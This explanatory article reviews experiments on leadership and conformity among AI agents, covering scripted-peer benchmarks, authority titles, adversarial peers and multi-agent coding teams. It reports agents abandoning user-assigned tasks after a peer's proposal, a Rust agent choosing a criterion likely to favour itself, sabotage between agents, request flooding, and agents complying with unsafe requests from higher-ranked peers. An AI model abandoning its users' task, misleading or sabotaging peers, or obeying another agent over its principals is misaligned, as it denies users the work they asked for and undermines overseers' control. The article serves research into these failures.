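# How groups of AI models follow a leader: experiments on adopted suggestions, conformity and abandoned tasks

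## What counts as following a leader

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, usually with tools, towards a goal that someone gave it. A coding agent, for example, might search a codebase, edit a file, run the tests and use the results to choose its next edit. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job, and one of them often sets the direction because the developer put it in charge, it is the stronger model, or it just sent the first message. That agent is the leader, and an agent that could adopt or reject its proposals is a follower.

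Researchers have started to measure how far AI agents go along with a leader. A team can get more done by quickly taking up a member's good proposal, but it can also spread one agent's mistake to everyone. In the worst case, the team drops its assigned work because one member suggested something else. Agents often agree for reasons other than following, so researchers need to define carefully when agreement counts as following.

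### How one agent's words reach another

A language model works only from its context, the text it is given as input for its next output. For an agent working alone, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a growing record of the agent's own steps. In a group, each agent has a separate context, so what one agent has read or worked out reaches another only if software passes it on.

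An orchestrator is an agent that hands out work to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a fairly typical setup. One session of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, acts as team lead. It starts the other sessions and gives each a written brief, but doesn't pass on its own conversation history. The agents share a task list, and each has a mailbox, which is a file the others write to. The system in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* is more like a tree. A root agent creates subagents, sends them messages and further tasks, can interrupt them, and writes the final answer itself.

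In Claude Code, a peer's message arrives as plain text with the sender's name on it. The receiving agent reads it between two tool calls, in the same context that holds the user's instructions. Claude Code also tells the agent that the message came from another session and not from the user. The software enforces some of Anthropic's limits on these messages, so a message cannot answer a permission prompt on the user's behalf, and a command inside it does not run. Other limits are only instructions to the model, such as the rule against changing permission settings because an agent in another session asked. None of these limits stops an agent from following a peer by dropping its own plan for the peer's, as long as the new plan needs no new permissions.

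Whether an agent *should* obey another agent depends on their roles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. An orchestrator is a principal for its subagents, but what the subagents send back counts as information, even if it contains instructions. An agent that represents somebody else, say in a negotiation, is not a principal, and Claude need not do as it asks. So "stop the migration and fix the tests" is close to an order when an orchestrator sends it to a subagent, but only a suggestion when a subagent sends it to an orchestrator. OpenAI's framework for deciding which instructions apply is called the Chain of Command. A subagent that complies with its orchestrator is mostly doing what its designers intended, while cases where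 nobody gave the follower a reason to obey are harder.

### Ways of becoming the leader

The simplest way to become a leader is to be appointed. In a Claude Code team, the main session is the lead for as long as it lasts and cannot hand over the role. But the lead can have less power than the title suggests. Anthropic explains that when a teammate in planning mode asks the lead to approve its plan, the software approves the plan on arrival and the lead never reviews it.

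Giving one agent a title doesn't reliably change what a group does, either. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One version of the prompt made a single agent the CEO and told later agents to take assignments from it, another prescribed team roles, and a third asked the agents to form teams. The prompt made little difference, and the games were bad under all three versions. The experiment compared whole projects, so it doesn't show whether agents adopted the CEO's individual proposals more often than those of other agents.

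Agents can also elect a leader. This complicates experiments, because an agent that voted for a candidate whose plan it liked will later seem to follow that plan, even though it favoured the plan before the election.

Leadership by rank may involve no powers, only an authority label, which is a few words in the prompt that call a peer a "manager" or an "expert". A stronger model can also lead weaker ones without a label. The others may follow it because its proposals are better or because it argues more persuasively for proposals that are no better, and the difference matters to whoever deployed the team.

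How much an agent writes also matters, because followers work from the text in their contexts, and an agent that writes most of the messages supplies much of that text. Acting first can have a similar effect. Anthropic warns its users about anchoring when debugging, where later investigation leans towards a theory once an agent has explored it. In a shared codebase, the first agent to act also has an advantage that doesn't depend on persuasion, since the others have to build around whatever is already there. A committed minority, a few agents fixed on one choice who never switch, may also be able to lead without any title.

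These routes overlap a lot in practice. An appointed lead usually speaks first and often writes the most, so observing an ordinary team won't show which route led the others to follow. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the routes one at a time.

### Following, correlated choice and learning

When most of a team does what the leader proposed, they may have followed the leader, or they may have chosen alike because they share a model and a prompt, without influencing one another. The second possibility is called correlated choice. Anthropic saw it in an early version of the game experiment, when 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same time and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop".

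Anthropic's explanation involves no leader. Agents differ only in their context, the software around the model and the model itself. When these match, agents tend to act alike, even when they have an enormous range of options. If a "CEO" had suggested that name a minute earlier, an observer could easily have counted the 18 agents that chose it as followers.

The same researchers ran a writers' workshop in which agents had no guidance on what to write about. Several agents, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This is arguably the clearer example of agents making the same choice without following a leader, since agents in separate runs presumably could not copy each other.

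Followers may also go along with a leader who knows something they don't. This is a kind of influence that a sensible colleague should accept. Anthropic tested what happens when agents don't accept it, using "hidden profile" tasks in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the deciding facts were scattered among individual members. A group could succeed only if members shared what they alone knew and the others believed them over the apparent consensus. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 picked the right option in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

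In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent could go wrong by trusting its peers. This listener agent chose routes and made similar decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The scouts were scripted peers, meaning that the experimenter wrote their messages in advance and presented them as coming from fellow agents. Nobody warned the listener about the liar, but the reports overlapped enough for contradictions to expose it eventually. As the lying increased, Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

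Conformity here is a change of answer or action towards what others say or do, compared with what the agent does alone. These results mean that a higher conformity score is not always better or always worse, since a model does badly with the scouts if it always trusts its peers, and badly on the hidden profiles if it never trusts a lone voice. To separate learning from deference, an experiment has to include leaders that are sometimes wrong in ways the follower could detect. A follower that is learning will take up good proposals more often than bad ones.

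### Measuring the leader effect

Correlated choice has a fairly simple remedy, which is to run the same situation without the proposal and subtract:

leader effect = P(adopt x | leader proposes x) − P(adopt x | nobody proposes x)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The experimenter estimates the first term from the adoption rate, which is the share of followers who take up the proposal or the share of trials in which they do. The second term is the baseline, which is how often agents make the same choice when nobody proposes it.

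In an invented example, a leader proposes that the team use a popular database, and followers adopt it in 90 of 100 trials. When nobody proposes anything, they pick it in 70 of 100. The leader effect is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. When the leader proposes an obscure database instead, followers adopt it in 45 of 100 trials, compared with 2 of 100 when nobody proposes anything, so the leader effect is 0.45 − 0.02 = 0.43. The leader has more than twice as much influence in the case of the obscure database, even though followers adopt it half as often.

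A leader effect also cannot exceed one minus the baseline. In the example, the effect for the popular database could not have been more than 30 points, even if every agent had followed the leader. Experiments are therefore more informative when the leader proposes something that agents rarely do on their own.

Many of the designs now used on language models go back to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who chose his task in this way. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after most or all of the others in the room, who were in on the experiment, had named the same wrong line. People matching the lines under ordinary conditions err less than 1% of the time. When the rest of the group unanimously chose the wrong line, 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. Franzen and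 Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found a similar error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers.

Asch's figure, however, comes from subjects who faced a majority, and a leader is a single member of the group. When only one person contradicted the subject, the error rate was 3.6%. We may therefore learn little about one leader's influence from an experiment in which ten scripted peers all give the same wrong answer.

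Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted Asch's design for a dozen fairly small open models that can read images. They kept only images that a model judged correctly with probability 1 when alone, then added wrong answers from supposed other participants to the prompt. The baseline error rate is therefore zero, so the probability of a wrong answer under pressure equals the difference in the formula.

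The formula may include influence that has nothing to do with leadership, because a proposal from anyone might sway a follower. Measuring that influence separately requires another condition, in which a peer with no special standing makes the same proposal. Bellina and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing only the description of the people who gave the wrong answers. Calling them scientists, policemen or judges raised conformity by about 15% on average compared with the neutral word "participants", and calling them kids or chatbots lowered it.

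In live teams, followers read each other's messages as well as the leader's, so ten agents that adopt a plan in one conversation are not ten independent observations. It is safer to count each team as one observation.

### From agreement to abandonment

Studies also differ in what they count as going along. The possible outcomes form a ladder:

1. Stated agreement: the follower writes that it agrees.
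2. Changed answer: it gives a different answer from the one it would give alone.
3. Changed action: it does something different, such as editing another file or calling another tool.
4. Coordinated group action: several followers carry out the proposal together, fitting their actions to one another.
5. Task abandonment: they stop or replace the assigned task before it is finished, without permission from whoever assigned it.

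Evidence for one level of following does not establish the next. Even agreement is uncertain evidence of a changed answer, because an answer given in front of others may be partly for show. Some of Asch's subjects went along with the group to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Most of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer than when told it would stay private. The models in that experiment output only a single letter, A or B, so it did not test whether they would delete a file because a peer told them to.

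Agents that take the same action are also not necessarily coordinating. The 18 agents that used the same branch name showed no sign of a joint plan. Identical action can also result from a lack of coordination. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

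Task abandonment, the strongest form of following, is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. The losers then handed the codebase to the agent working in Rust and gave up what their own users had asked for. This fits the definition of task abandonment, and it came after a peer's proposal. One Rust agent's reasoning shows that it looked for a criterion that would seem neutral and would probably favour Rust.

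Still, the three assignments could not all succeed, and a contest is gentler than the sabotage that occurred in many other runs. Agents in some runs also gave up without a contest. It is impossible to tell how much of the abandonment was due to the proposal without knowing how often the Mythos 5 agents would have conceded anyway.

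## One model tested against scripted peers

Most experiments on conformity in language models test one model at a time. The experimenter shows it messages from scripted peers and checks whether its answer changes. The model has no real team and no plan to carry out, so these experiments cover only the lower rungs of the ladder and mostly measure changed answers. Their advantage is control, since the experimenter can give one peer a title or a longer argument and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

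### How the design works

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, used a fairly complete version of the design:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question alone.
2. The experimenters add six short messages to the same chat, supposedly from peers. Mary goes with B, for example, and Jack, who has the label "team leader", chooses C.
3. The model answers the question again, with its first answer still in its context.
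4. The experimenters repeat the trial with one feature of the messages changed, such as how many peers agree.

Some experimenters instead ask the question without the peers' answers in a separate session. The model then reads the peers' answers without having already given its own in the same session.

A change from a right answer to a wrong one is a harmful revision, and a change from a wrong answer to the right one is a beneficial revision. Each has a rate:

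harmful revision rate h = P(final answer wrong | first answer right)

beneficial revision rate b = P(final answer right | first answer wrong)

These rates apply to different sets of questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the peers helped overall. That also depends on p, the share of questions that the model gets right alone. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, derive the net effect, which in this notation is:

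change in accuracy = (1 − p) × b − p × h

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right alone, and its peers correct half of its errors but mislead it on a fifth of its right answers. It gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and loses 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than errors to fix, so peer influence can lower its accuracy even when peers correct it at a much higher rate than they mislead it.

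### Unanimous peers and peers with a history

Much of the later work starts from BenchForm, a benchmark that Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. The model answers last, after six scripted peers who all give the same answer without any reasons. BenchForm has five interaction protocols:

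- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** the peers all give the right answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers all give the same wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers are right in several earlier rounds, then wrong on the final question.
- **Doubt:** the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds, then right on the final question.

Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were right, so it has to judge its peers' record for itself. Across the largest models from five families, Wrong Guidance turned an average of 23.5% of right answers into wrong ones, and Trust turned 31.3%. A longer history also increased the effect. Llama 3 70B lost 33.9% of its right answers after one earlier round with accurate peers and 44.4% after five.

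The Doubt protocol produced the highest average, 47.2%, which Weng and colleagues also count as conformity. But the peers give the right answer in the final round of Doubt, so a model that now gets the question wrong has been influenced by them without following them. Only the Wrong Guidance and Trust figures measure harmful following.

The models differed widely in how often they followed their peers. Qwen2 7B fixed 98.7% of its errors when the peers were right and gave up 95.3% of its right answers when they were wrong, which is close to copying. Llama 3.1 70B rarely changed its answers, fixing 12.0% of its errors and giving up 9.2% of its right answers. Qwen2 72B was more selective, with rates of 56.1% and 28.9%. However, a model is presumably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, and this alone could make it change them more often.

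Weng and colleagues also asked two of the models why they had gone along with their peers. Llama 3 70B's answers acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B's did so in only 7 of 260. Asking a model whether it was influenced is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its answers.

BenchForm's peers in the final round are all right or all wrong. Song and colleagues built a benchmark, KAIROS, that varies both the quality of the peers' answers and their history with the model. They first record the model's own answer to each question, then write the peers' answers based on it. A peer can support the model's answer, push the most plausible wrong alternative, or offer easier opposition by giving the least plausible wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if it was wrong. In the invented history before the question, the peers agreed with the model 0%,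 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.

The 2025 paper calls this history "trust". The published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, calls it "rapport", which seems the better word because a peer earns it by agreeing with the model, not by being right. When peers pushed the most plausible wrong option, Qwen2.5 14B lost 32.5% of its right answers if they had never agreed with it before and 46.0% if they always had. For the least plausible wrong option, the loss rose from 26.4% to 48.8%, so with full rapport the model did about as badly whichever of the two options peers pushed. Rapport had a much smaller effect when peers offered the right answer, raising the share of errors that the model fixed from 67.1% to 72.5%.

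Song and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and report that models typically lose more right answers than they gain when they see their peers' answers. The design of KAIROS contributes to this, because each peer takes one of the three roles with equal probability and gives a wrong answer in two of them, whether or not the model was right. A model that gives any weight to peers who are wrong two-thirds of the time will often do worse.

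### Number, strength and immediacy

Social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané developed for people, gives a way to organise these features. It treats conformity as a function of three variables:

conformity = f(N, S, I)

N is the number of people exerting influence, S is their strength (such as authority or expertise), and I is their immediacy (how close they are socially, in space or in time). The theory doesn't specify a single formula for f, but it predicts that conformity rises with all three.

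Bellina and colleagues varied strength, number and immediacy in their image-matching experiments. They tested strength with the authority labels in their prompts. For number, they showed the models up to ten wrong answers. Most models kept getting worse as the number grew, while a few levelled off at three or four, as people tend to. For immediacy, they told the model that it had a certain nationality or ethnicity, or that it belonged to "Group X", and attributed the wrong answers to members of the same group or a different one. Sharing a group raised conformity by nearly 60% in some cases, even when the group was just a letter. Describing the peers as far away, or their replies as old, lowered conformity by up to about 30%. A team of agents could easily contain similar cues, such as agent names or timestamps.

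Harder images also produced more conformity, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity in the model examined most closely. The model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect. If the effect of difficulty holds for other kinds of task, agents will be most easily influenced on work near the limit of their ability, where the people who deployed them are also least able to check the result.

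*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed, but ten peers often had no more effect than five, and in many cases had less. Models readily moved to an answer close to their own but hardly ever to one far from it. The paper suggests that a few agents proposing a series of small, plausible steps could therefore move a model further than a crowd proposing one big change.

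Evidence is mixed on whether a dissenting peer reduces conformity. Conformity on Bellina and colleagues' images dropped markedly when only 20% of the peers gave the right answer, and almost vanished when half did. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), which covers 23 models, finds that a single correct dissenter lowers conformity by 7.5 points on the exam questions of MMLU and by 16.0 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It attributes the drop to what the dissenter says rather than to the break in unanimity. But in BenchForm's Trust protocol, Qwen2 72B lost 39.9% of its right answers with one dissenter, compared with about 30% with none. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites another experiment in which a single correct ally increased conformity in most models. Developers probably shouldn't rely on one honest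 agent to protect the rest of the team.

### Consensus against authority

Qu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions. They independently varied how much the peers agreed and whether an authority label was present. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the harmful revision rate was 62.9%, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six gave the right answer, the beneficial revision rate was 51.5%, compared with 32.7%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

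The size of that asymmetry depends heavily on the baseline. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most votes. This presumably lowered harmful revision and raised beneficial revision, which makes the harm from unanimous wrong peers look larger and the help from unanimous right peers look smaller. Without subtracting the baseline, the rates are 62.9% for harmful revision and 51.5% for beneficial revision, and Qwen2.5 7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. In BenchForm, six of the seven Llama and Qwen models with detailed results fixed their errors at a higher rate than they gave up right answers. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got right differ in difficulty from those it got wrong. The peers in their study gave no reasons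 that could help a model solve a hard problem.

In another of their conditions, which is closer to a baseline where nobody proposes anything, all six peers said they were unsure. The models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Llama 3.1 8B changed 44.0%. Counting every changed answer as conformity would therefore include many changes that have little to do with the peers' proposals.

When a model's first answer was wrong and its peers all gave a different wrong answer, the model switched to theirs 56.8% of the time. This could mislead an orchestrator that takes a vote afterwards, because agents that started with different errors would now appear to confirm one another.

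The authority label had a smaller effect than agreement among the peers. When the peers were split, calling one of them something like "team leader" or "research director" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the peers were unanimous, the label added only two or three percentage points.

Qu and colleagues also increased the number of labelled peers from one to five, and models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the answer those peers endorsed, whether it was right or wrong. They attribute this to the labels. But the unlabelled peers always gave the opposing answer, so the labelled side also grew from a minority of one to a majority of five. The change in numbers alone could have produced much of the increase. Repeating the same five-to-one splits without labels would test this.

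### One dominant peer

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating a dominant agent. One agent makes the decision after reading a message from each of five peers, in random order. Some of the peers are adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong option, and the rest try to answer the question. Language models write the messages, but the decider never replies, so the peers are effectively scripted.

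The experiments vary the number of adversaries, the capability of the model behind them, the length of their arguments and their rhetorical style. Some of the questions come from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The text contains the answer in BBQ's disambiguated questions but not in its ambiguous ones, where the model should choose "unknown". Others come from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each.

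In the first experiment, all six agents run on the same model. The table gives the decider's accuracy, in per cent, on the BBQ questions about gender and the science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Decider and questions | Alone | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BBQ ambiguous | 95.9 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 82.7 | 38.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o, BBQ disambiguated | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 65.9 | 49.7 | 38.8 |
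| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 46.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BBQ ambiguous | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 93.7 | 56.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BBQ disambiguated | 83.4 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 65.1 | 40.2 | 27.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 42.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 8.3 |

A single adversary had very little effect, which resembles Asch's result that one person contradicting the subject caused few errors. Accuracy collapsed when adversaries held the majority. Each additional adversary also replaced an honest peer, so these figures reflect the balance of opinion and not just the number of wrong voices. The pattern persisted when a reasoning model, o4-mini, was the decider. Its accuracy on the ambiguous gender questions fell from 97.5% with honest peers to 21.5% with five adversaries. Honest peers also helped GPT-4o, which scored 7 points higher on the MMLU-Pro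 questions with five of them than it did alone.

The second experiment changes the model that writes the adversaries' arguments. Ko and colleagues call this variable perceived expertise, though the decider isn't told which model wrote the arguments and can judge expertise only from the text. With Qwen2.5 7B as the decider and three adversaries, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 29.9% when the adversaries ran on the same model, 22.6% when they ran on the stronger Qwen2.5 14B, and 25.2% when they ran on GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore lowered accuracy less than Qwen2.5 14B did, although it is the more capable model. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by text from its own family.

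Testing one stronger adversary among four honest peers comes closer to the case of a capable leader. For the 7B decider, replacing a single 7B adversary with a 14B one reduced accuracy by about 1 point on MMLU-Pro and 6 points on a task that required choosing the right software tool. For the 14B decider, changing which model wrote the adversary's argument made almost no difference. A strong agent's bad advice may therefore be a problem mainly for weaker subagents.

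The third experiment tests the dominant speaker effect, in which people who talk more in a group tend to have more influence, partly because others mistake talking for competence. Ko and colleagues kept a single adversary and extended its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs (from roughly 50 words to 250 for Qwen2.5 14B). On disambiguated BBQ questions, that model's accuracy fell by about 10 points, from 81.4% to 71.9% for gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% for race. Its accuracy on the ambiguous questions did not change.

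Elsewhere the effect was small. Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on BBQ, and both models lost less than 3 points on each MMLU-Pro subject group and each tool task. For the 14B model on the science and engineering questions, the effect was about two questions out of 600. Ko and colleagues write that one wordy peer can do as much damage as additional adversaries. That is roughly true for the 7B model on disambiguated BBQ, but in the 14B model, where length mattered most, a second adversary lowered the score by 16 to 18 points and the longer argument lowered it by only 10.

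Longer arguments usually contain more claims as well as more words, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The dominant speaker also sends only one message. An agent that dominates a real discussion may speak many times, reply to objections and choose what the group talks about next.

In the last experiment, three adversaries used appeals to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion. None of these styles gave them extra influence over the 7B model. With the 14B model, appeals to credibility and logic lowered accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group, and all three styles lowered scores on ambiguous BBQ questions by up to 7 points. These findings are in some tension with the August 2026 results from 23 models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, where stated reasons changed answers but asserted confidence made models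 more resistant. The two sets of results could both be right, because claiming to be an expert is not quite the same as sounding certain.

Ko and colleagues told the decider to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and in some prompts to combine all the agents' views into one conclusion. This makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because a decider that returns a wrong option recommended by all five peers is arguably following instructions. The comparisons between short and long arguments are less affected, because the instructions are the same in both.

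### Objections to the design

A language model's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of Asch's experiment and its result. The model may reproduce that result because it recognises the setup, in which case the trial would be weak evidence of how it behaves in a coding team. An experimenter can check for this by running the same trial with and without the experiment's name in the prompt, and by replacing the textbook material with invented material of the same structure. If the model conforms only when the prompt names the experiment, it seems more likely to be imitating the published result than showing a habit of deferring.

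The experiments above partly guard against this. BenchForm, KAIROS and the study by Ko and colleagues use reasoning and exam questions instead of lines. Bellina and colleagues did use lines, but one of their models produced almost identical results with colours and dots, so memory of the line test alone is unlikely to explain its results. Still, in all of these designs several peers give the same wrong answer just before the model's turn, which is the part a model would recognise most easily.

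A model might also realise that it is being tested without recognising the specific test, because it is strange for six colleagues to agree confidently on an obvious mistake. Suspicion could make the model more careful than it would be at work, or it could make it play along, so it isn't clear whether the measured rates are too high or too low. Recognising a test is a less convincing explanation for differences between closely matched prompts. It doesn't readily explain why a longer argument would sway Qwen2.5 14B on disambiguated questions but not on ambiguous ones. The design therefore provides better evidence about which features of a message sway a model than about how often agents in a working team will follow one another.

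The percentages also mean something different from Asch's. He tested many people, whereas a thousand trials with one model all test the same subject. A conformity rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of a team's agents will conform, because agents that are copies of one model may well all give way on the same questions.

Text in a prompt that asserts an answer may make a model more likely to choose it, even if the answer isn't attributed to anyone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), as its title indicates, attributes most of the measured conformity to this effect. Researchers who want to measure the influence of a *peer* would then need another baseline, with the same answer in the prompt but no speaker. The distinction matters less to someone running a team of agents, since a wrong answer that spreads is a problem either way, but it does affect the remedy, because removing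 titles and names won't help much if the answer alone causes most of the conformity.

Following a unanimous group can also be reasonable. Suppose a question has two options and each of six peers is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Their agreement then favours their answer by (0.6 / 0.4)⁶, or about 11 to 1. A model that is 90% sure of the other answer has odds of only 9 to 1 and ought to switch. In these experiments the experimenter made the peers give wrong answers, and the model has no way of knowing that. The calculation fails if the peers agree only because their choices are correlated, but few of the prompts give the model enough information to tell.

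Finally, scripted peers can't reply, so the model can't ask Mary why she chose B, point out an error in her reasoning or get her to change her mind. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their messages leave out such exchanges, and Weng and colleagues add that real agents may not see other agents' answers before giving their own. Live conversation could reduce a bad leader's influence, because followers can challenge the leader, or increase it, because the leader can keep arguing until they give in.

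## Conversations between agents of unequal rank or ability

When the leader and follower are both live models, either may have changed its position by the time they agree. Several experiments from 2026 pair agents that differ in rank, ability or both, and measure which one gives way.

### What a title changes

In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent had the role "General Public" and the other had an authoritative title. Both ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, and their prompts differed only in the name of the role. The General Public agent spoke first, and the two alternated for 12 turns in total. The researchers chose a task with no right answer so that the agents would not converge just because one of them was correct.

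The nine titles cover three kinds of authority, which come from a theory of social power by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven:

- **Legitimate power** comes from a formal position (judge, foreman, management).
- **Referent power** comes from respect or personal appeal (supervisor, leader, mentor).
- **Expert power** comes from knowledge or skill (specialist, expert, attorney).

Outside the conversation, each agent scored both texts out of 10, and the text with the higher score counted as its choice. The main measure is:

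A(t) = share of text pairs on which the General Public agent's choice at turn t matches the authority's choice at turn 2

Choi and colleagues define authority bias as a rise in A(t) from turn 1, before the authority has spoken, to turns 4, 8 and 12. The term usually means giving a high-ranking source more weight than its arguments deserve. Their measure is broader because it also counts agents persuaded by a good argument.

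Agreement rose in most cases, and nearly all of the rise came by turn 4. When DeepSeek R1 discussed texts from the Topical-Chat dataset, its agreement with the "Expert" rose from 91.7% to 100%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent power have more influence than legitimate power. Their results for GPT-4o support this. On the other dataset, FairEval, its agreement rose by an average of about 2 points with legitimate titles and 8 with each of the other two kinds. But DeepSeek R1's agreement rose by an average of 8 to 12 points with all three kinds, and on Topical-Chat legitimate power raised it slightly more than the others did. The datasets contain only 80 and 60 text pairs, so a difference of 2 points is one or two pairs. The ranking of the three kinds is therefore much less certain than the finding that agreement rises.

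A second experiment helps to explain the rise. Choi and colleagues took conversations between two General Public agents and gave the second speaker a title, without changing what either agent had said. With no title, the second GPT-4o agent's choice on FairEval matched the first agent's opening choice 91% of the time. The figure fell to 74% when the second agent was a "Mentor" and to 54% when it was a "Judge". The General Public agent was willing to change its answer whether or not its partner had a title. Choi and colleagues conclude that the authority gains influence by holding its position while the other agent gives way.

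The comparison with untitled pairs also suggests that little of the movement is due to rank. In untitled GPT-4o pairs, the first agent's agreement with the second still rose by 7.5 points on FairEval. With a title, the average rise was only about 5 points. The title did make a difference for DeepSeek R1, where agreement rose by about 14 points with a title and 5 without.

Authorities had no such influence when they scored both texts equally, which GPT-4o authorities did in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the title and dataset. On Topical-Chat, agreement with the GPT-4o "Expert" rose from 48.7% to 94.9% by turn 4 if it had preferred one of the texts, but fell from 52.4% to 4.8% if it had scored them equally. A tie gives the other agent no preference to adopt. The prompt also makes agents responsible for choosing the better text, so the General Public agent tends to settle on one. Either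 choice counts as disagreeing with the tie, so the fall in agreement is not a sign of resistance to authority.

Choi and colleagues compare everything with the authority's choice at turn 2, so their measure doesn't directly show whether the authority still held that view at the end. In a master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) recorded how often each agent gave way. Two agents rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. They then learned each other's titles and ratings and could revise their own ratings. An agent counted as giving way if its rating moved towards its partner's by more than 0.01. The results cover about 500 trials per condition, although the method section describes 50.

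| First agent | Second agent | First gave way (%) | Second gave way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal title | GPT-4.1 nano, equal title | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-4.1 nano, junior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal title | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal title | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |

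When both agents were copies of the same model, the titles affected both. In the mixed pairs, a senior title made GPT-4.1 nano, the more capable model, give way half as often, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way about three-quarters of the time regardless of its title. This fits the explanation that leaders gain influence by not giving way. It also suggests that a title has little effect on a weaker model.

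Barkett concludes that differences in ability matter more than rank. However, if agents were deferring to ability, the weaker model should have given way clearly more often than the stronger one, and with equal titles the two rates were almost the same. Both rates could be so much higher in the mixed pairs because those agents disagreed more at the start. Two copies of a model probably start with closer ratings than two different models do, and an agent can't move towards a rating that it already shares.

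### Bosses and subordinates

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave agents fuller descriptions of who they were, rather than only a title. They used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, manager and employee, and head chef and sous chef. They tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, in conversations of up to 10 to 15 turns.

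To measure persuasion, the researchers had one agent try to change the other's mind, starting from the opening of an existing persuasive dialogue. To measure harmful compliance, they had one agent ask the other for something from a list of requests that models are supposed to refuse. Some of these requests are fairly mild, such as telling a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether the other agent had been persuaded or had complied.

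With all six models, bosses persuaded more often than subordinates and got more compliance with unsafe requests. Depending on the model, subordinates succeeded in 16% to 25% of persuasion conversations and bosses in 18% to 31%. Agents complied with 5% to 8% of unsafe requests from subordinates and 7% to 12% of those from bosses. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini suggests that the models are copying the dynamics of human conversations in their training data.

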